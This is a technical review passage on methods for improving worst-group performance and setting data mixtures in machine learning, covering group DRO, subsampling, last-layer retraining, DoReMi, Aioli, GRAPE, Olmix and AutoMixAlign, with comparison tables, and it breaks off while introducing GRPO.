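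Using a smaller network is another way to prevent a perfect fit. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different widths on CelebA, giving every group the same total weight. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit all the training data had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower.

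They suggest that a large network can rely on the shortcut and memorise the few examples where it fails. A small network can't memorise them, so it has to find a feature that works for both groups. In their simulations, larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones on the worst group once the groups were equal in size.

### Balancing the groups

The easiest way to make groups equal in size is to discard examples from the larger ones. In the 2020 experiments, a large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it, both on average and on the worst group.

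Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared this *subsampling* with group DRO and with *reweighting*, which here means sampling every group equally often from the full dataset. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each one five times. They also added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

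| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Reweighting | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO had the highest average only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%, and the differences between the methods were within the variation across runs. Subsampling also took a median of 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 39 for group DRO. ERM scored 22 points higher on Waterbirds and 32 points higher on CelebA than in the 2019 experiments, so tuning can matter as much as the choice of method.

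The tuning relied on group labels in the validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 points for subsampling, 15 for group DRO and 17 for reweighting. So a method that doesn't use group labels during training may still depend on them for tuning.

MultiNLI was different because its shortcut is rarely available. Negation words appear in the second sentence of only about 7% of its training pairs, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Balancing all six groups by subsampling removes the shortcut but leaves only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that group DRO does better because it can correct for the shortcut less drastically.

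### Why discarding data can beat reweighting it

When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting and 10 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for subsampling. The maximum-margin classifier helps explain this difference because it depends only on the positions of the training examples nearest the boundary. Positive weights therefore don't change it, but discarding data can, by removing some of those examples.

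Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, show why removing examples from the larger class can help. Suppose two classes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −4 and 4, and the training set has 10,000 examples of the first class and 100 of the second. The larger class's most extreme examples tend to lie further from its centre because it has more examples. On average, its highest value is 3.85 above its centre, while the smaller class's lowest value is 2.51 below its own. The nearest examples of the two classes are therefore at about −0.15 and 1.49, which puts the boundary midway between them, at 0.67.

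That boundary misclassifies about 0.04% of the smaller class, whereas a boundary at zero would misclassify 0.003%. Keeping only 100 examples of the larger class moves the boundary back to zero on average.

The benefit of discarding data depends on the tails of the distribution. If the values in each class were uniform over a fixed range, even 100 examples would come close to the edge of the range, and discarding data would make little difference. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove similar results for groups within classes, where an imbalance tilts the boundary instead of shifting it. Their analysis covers linear classifiers on separable data, so it is a plausible but unproven explanation for deep networks.

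### Retraining only the last layer

Subsampling an entire dataset also discards images that a network could use to learn what birds look like. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) avoid this by learning features from all the data and using balanced data only to retrain the last layer, which combines those features into a prediction.

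"Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations" found that ordinary training often learns the right features anyway. For a network trained on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when the test backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. For a network trained only on images whose backgrounds matched the birds, the same change raised it from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks could recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

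Their method, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), has three steps:

1. Train the network on all the training data with ERM.
2. Take a balanced subset of the validation data, with equally many examples from each group.
3. Keep the network's features fixed and fit a new last layer to this subset by logistic regression.

They repeat the last two steps with ten random subsets and average the resulting layers. The table compares worst-group accuracy in per cent.

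| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

DFR roughly matches group DRO except on MultiNLI, and it needs no group labels for the main training set. The comparison slightly favours DFR, which trains on validation examples that group DRO uses only for tuning. DFR also can't recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues found this when the shortcut was perfectly reliable in training and much simpler than the right feature, as with handwritten digits placed above photographs of cars and trucks.

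Later work found that retraining the last layer could help even when the held-out data was as imbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. When they controlled the group proportions in both stages, retraining generally beat ERM only if the held-out data was better balanced than the training data. They conclude that earlier methods without group labels succeeded mainly by improving the balance indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples the first model got wrong. Their experiments didn't support their initial suspicion that retraining led to a better maximum-margin classifier.

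### When the weights do change the result

The zero-loss argument fails if the model can't fit every label. In the two biased coins example, identical inputs have different labels, so no model can reach zero loss and the weights determine the prediction. Text generation is similar, since the same opening words can continue in many ways. Sagawa's 2019 paper notes that trade-offs between groups arise naturally in text generation.

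Limited capacity has the same effect, whether it comes from a small network, a strong penalty or inputs that leave out useful information. For instance, MixMax's gains over balancing were clearest after Thudi and Maddison removed most of the input features.

Short training also preserves the influence of the weights. Hill and colleagues found that a retrained last layer was still far from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. The theoretical limit may therefore have little bearing on a model that trains for a few epochs. Zhai and colleagues reply that early stopping has helped on some easy tasks, but broader comparisons on real applications found no significant improvement over ERM even with early stopping.

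Another option is to change the loss. The effect of the weights fades in logistic regression because the loss falls exponentially as m grows. Zhai and colleagues point to a 2022 proposal for losses that fall more slowly, as a power of m. In the example with inputs at −1 and 1, if the positive example had a weight of 100, a loss that falls as 1/m would keep the boundary near −0.65 permanently.

### What works best on newer benchmarks

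No method performs best in all the recent comparisons, which use different data, models and group labels. None did in 2023 either, when *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues) tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and found improvements only for certain kinds of shift.

The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared group DRO, DFR, counterfactual knowledge distillation and two other methods on small, heavily biased image datasets. It found counterfactual knowledge distillation the most consistently effective. This method makes copies of training images with slight alterations that would change the model's decision, and uses them to break the link between shortcut and label. The study applied group DRO to a model that was already biased, which is not how developers normally use it. It also found tuning unreliable because the validation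 sets had so few minority examples.

Much of the other recent evidence uses older models or repeats earlier results. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses ResNet-50 and BERT, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) takes all its group DRO results from earlier papers. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), minimising CVaR, which needs no group labels, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 64.9% to 73.1%, well below the best results with group labels.

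A better pretrained model can help more than a new weighting method. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports much higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI with DeBERTa-v3, a newer language model, than with BERT. The paper's method, *whitening*, makes the features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance before the last layer is fitted. It also improved DFR's accuracy on Waterbirds when every group counted equally.

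But large pretrained models haven't removed the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested models without further training, on CelebA and on car images where both the background and a nearby object can mislead them. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on questions about images covering 124 misleading patterns, and even the best models often relied on these patterns. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples improved accuracy on patterns absent from the fine-tuning data but lowered overall performance.

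*STaR-DRO* found that when models produced structured outputs from text, standard DRO lowered the average group loss compared with ordinary fine-tuning but made the outputs less accurate. F1, a score that penalises both missed and false labels, fell by 2.11 points for broad labels and 1.35 for finer ones. The paper's reweighting method, designed to be more stable, raised both scores by 1.13 points.

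## Do worst-case mixtures improve language-model pretraining?

A language model's loss stays well above zero throughout pretraining, so the domain weights continue to affect training, unlike in a classifier that fits every training label. DoReMi (2023) is the best-known attempt to set these weights with a worst-case rule. Its published gains were large, but in half of the settings in a later comparison, it did worse than sampling equally from every domain. Recent methods mostly aim for good average performance.

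### How DoReMi works

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use two small models to choose the mixture for a large one:

1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way on some initial mixture.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size with group DRO. Each batch draws equally from every domain, and the domain weights respond to how far the proxy's loss exceeds the reference model's.
3. Average the weights over all the steps, and train the large model in the ordinary way on data drawn in those proportions.

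Using excess loss prevents domains that are merely hard to predict from getting all the weight. Xie and colleagues checked this by running the method on raw loss instead, with 280-million-parameter models. Although this version aimed to reduce the highest raw loss, its mixture gave a loss of 2.66 on the worst domain, compared with 2.39 for the dataset's default mixture and 2.19 for the excess-loss version.

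The group DRO update requires non-negative losses, so any token's negative excess loss is set to zero before averaging over the domain. This changes the objective slightly. Suppose the proxy's loss is 0.2 above the reference model's on half of a domain's tokens and 0.2 below it on the other half. The average excess is zero, but the clipped average is 0.1, so the domain can gain weight even though the proxy matches the reference model on average.

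### The results on the Pile

The main test used the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte text dataset with 22 domains. Its creators had chosen the default domain weights by judgement. The reference and proxy models each had 280 million parameters, and the final model had 8 billion. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the final model.

The table shows five of the domains. Log-perplexity is the average loss per token, so lower is better.

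| Domain | Default share | DoReMi share | Log-perplexity, default | Log-perplexity, DoReMi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 11.2% | 60.6% | 1.64 | 1.41 |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% | 1.67 | 1.42 |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% | 1.66 | 1.35 |
| StackExchange | 9.3% | 1.5% | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| PubMed Central | 10.7% | 0.5% | 1.60 | 1.46 |

Log-perplexity fell on all 22 domains, dropping from 1.71 to 1.46 on the worst one. Average accuracy on five tasks, mostly question answering, rose from 20.0% to 26.6%. After 75,000 steps, the model matched the final accuracy of a model trained on the default mixture for 200,000 steps.

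The model improved on PubMed Central even with 95% less data from that domain. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable domains need few examples, and that a model can learn little from very noisy ones. They illustrate this with three domains that use only three tokens. A model estimates each domain's token probabilities from counts, starting from a guess that all three tokens are equally likely, which is weighted as one observation. The table gives the expected squared error for two ways of dividing 30 samples among the domains.

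| Domain | Token probabilities | Error with 10, 10 and 10 samples | Error with 11, 19 and 0 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully predictable | 1, 0, 0 | 0.0055 | 0.0046 |
| In between | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.0397 | 0.0224 |
| Pure noise | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.0551 | 0 |

All three errors fall because the starting guess is already right for the noisy domain, so samples can only make it worse. With real domains, the starting guess is never already right, but training on one domain can improve performance on another, which the example leaves out. For instance, a model may learn much of what it needs for medical papers from web pages.

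The Pile results are weaker evidence for the worst-case rule than they appear. With the default mixture, the losses on the 22 domains all lay between 1.58 and 1.71, and the worst domain was only 0.07 above the average. DoReMi lowered the worst-case loss by 0.25 and the average loss by 0.24. Any mixture that improved the model on every domain would have had much the same effect on the worst one. The default weights were also hand-picked, and the test on the Pile did not include equal weights as a baseline.

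Xie and colleagues did start from equal weights on a second dataset, GLaM, which has eight domains. One round of DoReMi gave about the same accuracy as equal weights. A second round, with a reference model trained on the first round's mixture, roughly matched the accuracy of weights that GLaM's developers had tuned on downstream tasks. This result is arguably more impressive than the one on the Pile, because DoReMi did not use those tasks.

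### Bigger proxies gave worse weights

If the proxy stands in for the large model, a bigger proxy ought to give better weights. Up to 280 million parameters it did.

| Source of the 8B model's mixture | Worst-domain log-perplexity | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Default weights | 1.71 | 20.0% |
| 70M proxy | 1.63 | 21.1% |
| 150M proxy | 1.56 | 22.5% |
| 280M proxy | 1.46 | 26.6% |
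| 1B proxy | 1.58 | 22.4% |

The one-billion-parameter proxy gave 33% of the weight to OpenWebText2 and 12% to Pile-CC, whereas the 280-million-parameter proxy gave them 10% and 61%. OpenWebText2 and Pile-CC are both collections of web pages, so the two mixtures are more alike than they look from these percentages, but the final models still differed a lot. Xie and colleagues think the space of possible weights may have several local optima.

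They also compared models of equal size. The table gives the worst-domain log-perplexity for ordinary training on the default mixture, ordinary training on DoReMi's mixture, and the proxy model.

| Model size | Default mixture | DoReMi mixture | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280M | 2.39 | 2.19 | 2.33 |
| 510M | 2.14 | 2.14 | 2.23 |
| 760M | 2.05 | 2.00 | 2.15 |
| 1B | 1.94 | 1.92 | 2.11 |

At 510 million parameters and above, the proxy had a higher loss than the default model on all 22 domains. This is a problem for the method because the proxy is the only model trained with DRO. Xie and colleagues suspect the cause is that the proxy reweights domains, whereas the main model resamples them. Reweighting makes the gradients noisier, and the effect could be large with 22 domains and very uneven weights.

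The improvement from DoReMi's mixture also nearly disappeared in these tests, falling from 0.20 at 280 million parameters to 0.02 at one billion. The improvement of 0.25 at 8 billion doesn't fit that pattern. Accuracy on the five tasks still rose by about two points on average.

### What the weights leave out

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aioli*, describe DoReMi and several rival methods with one equation, which they call a *mixing law*. It predicts the loss on domain i after the next stretch of training:

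new L_i = L_i − Σ_j A_ij w_j.

The entry A_ij is the amount by which training on domain j lowers the loss on domain i. To lower the total loss, a developer should raise the weight of the domain with the largest column total, Σ_i A_ij.

Suppose a certain amount of training on web text lowers the loss on web text by 0.05 and on code by 0.04, while the same amount of training on code lowers the loss on code by 0.06 and on web text by 0.01. Web text gives the larger total reduction, 0.09 against 0.07, so its weight should go up. A developer who looked only at each domain's effect on itself would compare 0.05 with 0.06 and raise the weight of code instead.

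DoReMi has this problem because its matrix in the shared equation is diagonal, with A_ii based on domain i's excess loss. Training on web text can lower the proxy's loss on code and so reduce code's weight, but the update gives web text no credit for this. DoGE (Fan et al., 2023) fills in the whole matrix with dot products between the domains' gradients. Skill-It, also from 2023, first trains one model on each domain and measures how its loss changes on all the others.

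Chen and Hu's team checked the equation against real training runs. With a matrix fitted to the results, the equation explained about 95% of the variation in loss, so the linear form is reasonable over short stretches. The existing methods often used matrix entries that were far from the fitted ones, and methods with more accurate entries tended to do better.

They then compared the methods with *stratified sampling*, which draws equally from every domain and needs no extra runs. The six settings used two, three or all seven of the sources in SlimPajama, a public text dataset. The perplexities with stratified sampling ranged from 16.5 to 47.2, and the table shows how much each method changed them. (Perplexity is the exponential of the log-perplexity, so negative changes are improvements.)

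| Method | Settings improved, of 6 | Best change | Worst change | Extra training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 4 | −0.6 | +0.5 | 10 |
| Data mixing laws | 4 | −0.6 | +1.6 | 10 |
| Skill-It | 5 | −0.7 | +0.6 | One per domain |
| DoReMi | 3 | −0.4 | +6.9 | 2 |
| DoGE | 1 | −0.7 | +1.8 | 1 |
| Aioli | 6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |

None of the earlier methods beat stratified sampling every time. DoReMi's two worst results, 5.3 and 6.9 points worse than stratified sampling, came in the small settings that combined GitHub code with web text. Aioli, the team's own method, estimates the matrix of cross-domain effects during the main run. To do this, it spends part of each round training on one domain at a time, in shuffled order, and records how every domain's loss changes. Its gains were reliable but small, averaging 0.27 points.

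These tests score average perplexity, which doesn't directly measure DoReMi's objective, and a worst-case method may reasonably give up some average performance. The models also had only 160 million parameters, and the runs were short. At 16,384 tokens per step, the 5,000-step runs used about 82 million tokens and the longest about 655 million.

The averages are still relevant to the worst case. In this comparison, DoReMi's reference model was itself trained with stratified sampling, so stratified sampling has an excess loss of zero on every domain, apart from random variation between runs. In the three settings where DoReMi raised the average, its loss on at least one domain must have been higher than the reference model's, so it did worse than stratified sampling on its own objective. In the other three, the averages don't show which method did better on that objective.

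### Worst-case weights on tasks

A developer could also use the equation to combine transfer with a worst-case aim, by giving more weight to the rows for domains or tasks on which the model does badly instead of weighting all rows equally when summing each column of the matrix. GRAPE, from Fan and colleagues, does roughly this. It updates its source and task weights while the main model trains, so it needs no proxy model.

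GRAPE defines "doing badly" by a task's *rate of improvement*, the share of its current loss that one training step removes:

r_n = (loss before − loss after) / loss before.

If one task's loss falls from 2.00 to 1.98 and another's from 4.00 to 3.97, the rates are 1% and 0.75%, so the second task gains weight even though its loss fell by more. With source weights α and task weights z, the problem at each step is

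max_α min_z Σ_n Σ_k z_n α_k G_nk,

where G_nk is the dot product between source k's gradient and task n's gradient, with the latter divided by the task's loss. This expression is linear in each set of weights, so for a single step the minimax theorem applies whatever the shape of the network's loss. The difficulty lies in going from single steps to a whole run. Fan and colleagues prove convergence only under strong convexity, which they acknowledge doesn't hold for language models.

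The task weights and the source weights both get an exponentiated gradient update every 100 steps. A task gains weight if its gradient points away from the current direction of training, and a source gains weight if its gradient aligns with those of the neglected tasks. In a test with seven sources and six tasks, the updates added about 15% to the number of gradient computations.

DoGE is the most informative comparison because, in these experiments, it also chose sources by their gradients but gave every task the same weight. The table shows accuracy in per cent for models with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 7.8 billion tokens from a dataset with 20 topic clusters.

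| Task | Equal shares | DoGE | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 28.1 | 29.6 | 28.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 53.0 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| LogiQA | 28.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| PIQA | 62.7 | 61.7 | 65.6 |
| SciQ | 84.0 | 86.4 | 84.5 |
| HellaSwag | 32.3 | 31.1 | 34.2 |
| Average | 48.1 | 48.7 | 49.6 |

DoGE gained more than GRAPE on three of the six tasks but fell below equal shares on the other three. GRAPE matched or beat equal shares on all six and had a higher average than DoGE. It reached the final average accuracy of equal shares with about 40% fewer tokens. At 125 million parameters, GRAPE beat six alternatives on average, scoring 44.2% against 42.5% for the next best, although its LogiQA score dropped by 0.3 points. Scores on LogiQA and ARC-Challenge are close to chance at these model sizes, so small differences there mean little.

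The clearest benefit came in a multilingual experiment. Fan and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia text in six widely used languages and measured the loss on eight others. GRAPE, whose worst-case aim is meant to spread the benefit evenly, had a lower loss than both equal shares and DoGE on all eight. RegMix, which minimises a predicted average, helped with most of the languages but did worse than equal shares on Dutch and Danish. CRISP, which picks sources by their similarity to the targets, helped only with Turkish.

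However, a task can improve slowly because its loss has reached its floor, not because it has been neglected. The rule will then move task weight towards it although no data can help. Late in training, the task weights for the larger of the two model sizes did concentrate on a single hard task, while those for the smaller stayed spread over several. Fan and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to conflicts between tasks. They also found the benefits less distinct when the domains were broad sources instead of fine-grained topics.

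### Predicting the loss from many small runs

In their survey of data mixing, Chen and colleagues describe DoReMi and DoGE as an early approach that transfers poorly, because developers must repeat the whole procedure whenever they change the model, the training settings or the list of domains. Instead of adjusting weights inside a single proxy run, other researchers now train many small models on different fixed mixtures, fit a formula that predicts performance from the mixture, and use it to choose the mixture with the best predicted performance.

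One of the first such formulas is the data mixing law of Ye and colleagues, which predicts the loss on task i as

L_i(w) = c_i + a_i exp( Σ_j t_ij w_j ).

Here c_i is a floor that no mixture can get below, a_i scales the part that the mixture can change, and t_ij is negative if domain j helps with task i. Like the full matrix in *Aioli*, the t_ij let every domain affect every task. RegMix uses decision trees instead of a formula, and others use Gaussian processes.

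*Olmix*, which the Allen Institute for AI developed while building its Olmo 3 models, tested these choices. The number of small runs needed grew in proportion to the number of domains, and the default is three times the number of domains plus three, or 75 runs for 24 domains. The exponential formula gave the best overall results. The optimisation also limits how often the final run may repeat a domain's data, since small runs on plentiful data wouldn't reveal problems caused by repetition.

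Developers also keep adding and revising datasets, and each change could require a new set of runs. *Olmix* reduces the number of runs by keeping the relative weights of the unchanged domains fixed and recalculating only the rest. Across five updates, ending with 64 domains, this took 74% fewer small runs than starting over each time and kept 95% of the benefit.

### Does the best mixture change with model size?

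These methods save computation only if a mixture that works for a small model also works for a large one. RegMix assumes that the *ranking* of mixtures stays the same across model sizes. *Olmix* tested this by training small models of several sizes and one-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures. The rank correlation with the large models was about 0.9 for small models with at least 15 million parameters, but only 0.73 for those with one million, the size RegMix had recommended.

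The best mixture can change as the data budget grows even when the rank correlation is high, because the correlation mostly reflects differences between good and bad mixtures rather than the order among the best few. For example, suppose the loss on one domain falls as 1/n after n units of data and the loss on another falls more slowly, as 1/√n. With a budget of 100 units, the total loss is lowest when the first domain gets 33% of the data. With 10,000 units, its best share is only 13%, because the model has already learned most of what it can from that domain. Chen and colleagues describe the same pattern in practice, with code and mathematics deserving more weight when the budget is small and diverse web text becoming more valuable as the budget grows.

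Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, find a similar shift with model size. They treat a model's size M as a limited capacity that training divides among hidden types of content. Each type's loss falls as a power of the capacity it receives, and training divides the capacity to minimise the weighted total. Under some simplifying assumptions, the predicted loss is

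L(w, M) = C + Σ_i K_i / ( s_i(w)^{α_i} · M^{β_i} ),

where s_i(w) is the share of content type i in mixture w, and the other symbols are fitted constants. If every β_i were the same, the best mixture wouldn't depend on M. When they differ, the types with a large β_i matter less and less as models grow, and the best mixture shifts towards the others.

In one experiment, going from a small to a large model lowered the loss on mathematics 2.4 times as much as going from the small model to a medium one. For general knowledge, the ratio was 4.3, so knowledge gained relatively more than mathematics from the step from medium to large. Consistent with this, the predicted best mixtures give more weight to knowledge data and less to mathematics and code as model size increases.

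They fitted the formula on models with up to 7 billion parameters, of which 150 million are active for any one token, and tested it on a model with 55 billion, of which 1.2 billion are active. The score is a weighted average over seven benchmarks. With balanced weights, the mixture that was best on small models scored 51.4% when applied unchanged to the large model, above the best hand-designed mixture (49.6%) but below the formula's mixture (53.2%). With the weights shifted towards mathematics, the formula's lead over the small-model mixture grew from 1.8 to 4.9 points (49.7% against 44.8%).

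The best share for a source also changes when its data is limited. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 training runs that mixed a scarce source with a plentiful one. With fresh text from the plentiful source mixed in, the best number of passes over the scarce source reached 15 to 20. An earlier rule of thumb, which limited repetition to about four passes, came from training on a single repeated dataset.

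Sedova and colleagues mixed 50 million tokens of German with English and found that the best German share was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million. Most of this difference arises because the larger model trained on about five times as many tokens. Both shares amount to roughly 20 passes through the German text. Larger models also overfit sooner at a given share, though they still reached a lower loss. Worst-case mixing tends to give small, neglected domains more weight, so a share that looks safe in a short proxy run can repeat their text far too many times in a long one.

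### What developers optimise now

Recent methods optimise an average. *Olmix* minimises the unweighted average loss over 52 tasks, while Li, Gu and Zhang let the user choose the weights. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a production example with the same kind of objective. Poolside, which builds models for programming, set the mixture for M.1, the first of the two models, by hand. For XS.2, which has 33 billion parameters with 3 billion active per token, it used an automated system called AutoMixer.

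AutoMixer trains about 60 small models, each on about 60 billion tokens, with different mixtures of more than 50 groups of data. It then fits a separate predictor for each of five capabilities: coding, mathematical reasoning, science, common sense and general knowledge. With f_j(w) as the predicted score on capability j, it looks for the mixture that maximises

Σ_j v_j f_j(w)

minus a penalty for moving far from a hand-designed starting mixture. The numbers v_j express how much Poolside cares about each capability. In the final mixture, raw code, synthetic data and text related to code made up 56% of the total.

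Poolside tested an optimised mixture on a model with 3 billion parameters. Compared with the hand-designed mixture, it raised scores by 43% on the coding benchmark HumanEval+ and by 41% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but lowered them by 6.8% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge and by about 1% on each of three common-sense benchmarks (all relative changes). A weighted sum permits this trade-off, which may well be the right one for a company that sells coding models.

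Some recent evidence even favours giving high-loss domains less weight. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, keep the sampling proportions fixed and multiply each domain's loss by a weight proportional to 1/√loss. They argue that high-loss domains have noisier gradients and that this weighting evens out the noise. In one test with seven knowledge tokens for every mathematics token, the weight on mathematics averaged 2.3 times the weight on knowledge, so the loss on knowledge was about five times as high. A worst-case rule based on raw loss would instead have given knowledge more weight than mathematics.

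Accuracy rose from 27.7% to 39.8% on GSM8K and from 31.4% to 32.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In a longer run that also included code, with 1.5 billion parameters and 240 billion tokens, scores rose on all five benchmarks, by 7.8 points on average. Four of the five test mathematics or programming, where extra weight on low-loss data helps. *Beyond Data Schedule* also compares its rule with unweighted training and fixed weights, but not with weighting by excess loss. Its results are therefore evidence against giving the most weight to data with the highest raw loss, but they don't test DoReMi's use of excess loss.

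Developers who already have predictors like AutoMixer's could pursue a worst-case aim without any more training runs. With w_0 as the hand-designed mixture, they would maximise

min_j [ f_j(w) − f_j(w_0) ]

instead of the weighted sum. The solution would never be a mixture that the predictors expect to make any capability worse, because keeping w_0 already gives a value of zero. If the developers used the exponential formula for losses, the corresponding problem would also be convex, as in the worst-case version of MixMin. The main drawback is that a minimum is more sensitive to prediction errors than a sum is. Errors in five predictors partly cancel when a developer adds them up, but a single predictor that is too pessimistic can determine the whole mixture.

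## Does worst-case mixing help in fine-tuning, preference training and robotics?

Fine-tuning datasets are small compared with pretraining ones, so a developer can train a specialist model for each task and measure how far a shared model falls behind it. In most published tests, worst-case weighting improved performance on the weakest task or group, though some of the improvement came from other changes, such as discarding examples the model learns nothing from.

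### A specialist for every task

In *preference training*, a language model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which is marked as better. A common method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), measures how much each answer's log-probability has changed since the start of training. If m is the change for the better answer minus the change for the other, the loss is log(1 + e^(−βm)), where β is a positive constant. The loss starts at 0.693, when m = 0, and falls as m grows.

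Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, combine DPO with excess loss. They train a specialist θ_i on each task's dataset D_i and record its loss on every example. They then train a generalist θ on

min_θ max_i E_{z∼D_i} [ max( ℓ(θ, z) − ℓ(θ_i, z), 0 ) ].

As in DoReMi, negative excess losses count as zero, so an example stops affecting training once the generalist matches the specialist on it. The generalist is the final model, whereas DoReMi uses the mixture weights from its proxy to train a second model, for which they might work less well.

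The method has two versions. AMA-R samples every task equally and multiplies each task's loss by its weight. AMA-S uses the weights as sampling probabilities, so it rarely measures the loss on tasks with low weights. To correct for this, it uses EXP3, a bandit algorithm related to the Exp3-IX method described earlier. EXP3 divides a sampled task's excess loss by the task's current weight to make up for the rounds in which that task isn't sampled. AMA-S also samples tasks equally some of the time, so every task keeps some chance of being sampled.

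For convex losses, both AMA-R and AMA-S have an error of order 1/√T after T rounds. The AMA-R rate follows from a group DRO result by Sagawa and colleagues. Corrado and colleagues prove the AMA-S rate, but for ordinary losses instead of excess losses.

They tested both versions on a 7-billion-parameter language model, using benchmarks for helpfulness, coding and avoiding toxic text. The table shows the average benchmark score and, in brackets, the largest number of points by which the model trailed the relevant specialist on any benchmark.

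| Method | Helpfulness and coding | Helpfulness and safety | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 35.1 (14.4) | 49.4 (10.7) | 51.0 (4.8) |
| Equal sampling | 35.5 (15.8) | 53.2 (2.1) | 45.0 (24.5) |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 39.4 (4.5) | 50.5 (5.4) | 51.5 (3.8) |
| AMA-R | 41.8 (2.4) | 53.5 (1.4) | 54.4 (4.1) |
| AMA-S | 40.2 (6.7) | 53.8 (0.7) | 53.2 (3.7) |

Both versions of AutoMixAlign had a higher average than every baseline in all three tests. The evidence is weaker for worst-case performance, which the method optimises. With all three tasks, averaging the specialists' parameters gave about the same largest shortfall as AutoMixAlign. Equal sampling came close to AutoMixAlign in the second test but ruined coding performance in the third.

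Training the specialists and then the generalist takes about twice as many steps as ordinary DPO, however many tasks there are.

Resampling has an advantage when there are many small tasks. Corrado and colleagues combined 10,000 safety examples with ten copies of a 250-example coding dataset, treating each copy as a separate task. In one pass of 12,500 examples, AMA-R drew only 1/11 of them (about 1,136) from the safety data, and at most 90% of its model's outputs were non-toxic. AMA-S, the resampling method, soon sampled far more safety data and reached almost 100%.

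### Groups of people with different preferences

The domains can also be groups of people. Ordinary DPO on pooled preferences mostly fits the largest group's preferences. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) instead minimises the highest loss of any group, using alternating updates like those of group DRO. It also adds the group's identity to the prompt. Without it, no shared model could satisfy two groups that disagree, as with the earlier domains that had conflicting labels.

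They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, the preferred answer was the country's most popular one and the rejected answer was a random alternative. The baseline was IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss that discourages extreme probabilities. The robust version of IPO lowered the worst group's loss, raised the lowest group accuracy and narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups. It did this mainly by giving more weight to the two groups on which the model was least accurate before preference training.

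Ramesh and Hu's team warn that optimising for the worst case may be too conservative and reduce average performance, and they describe a version with an adjustable trade-off. They also say their method has no significant advantage when the groups are similar in size and difficulty. In simulations where the groups differed only in size, weighting each group by the inverse of its size came fairly close to the robust method. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, those weights made no difference, and the robust method had a lower worst-case loss than ordinary training.

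### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates its own answers and learns from the rewards they receive. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a widely used method for reasoning tasks, samples a group of answers to each prompt. Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer out of four is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, its advantage is 0.75/0.43 = 1.73 and each wrong answer's is −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

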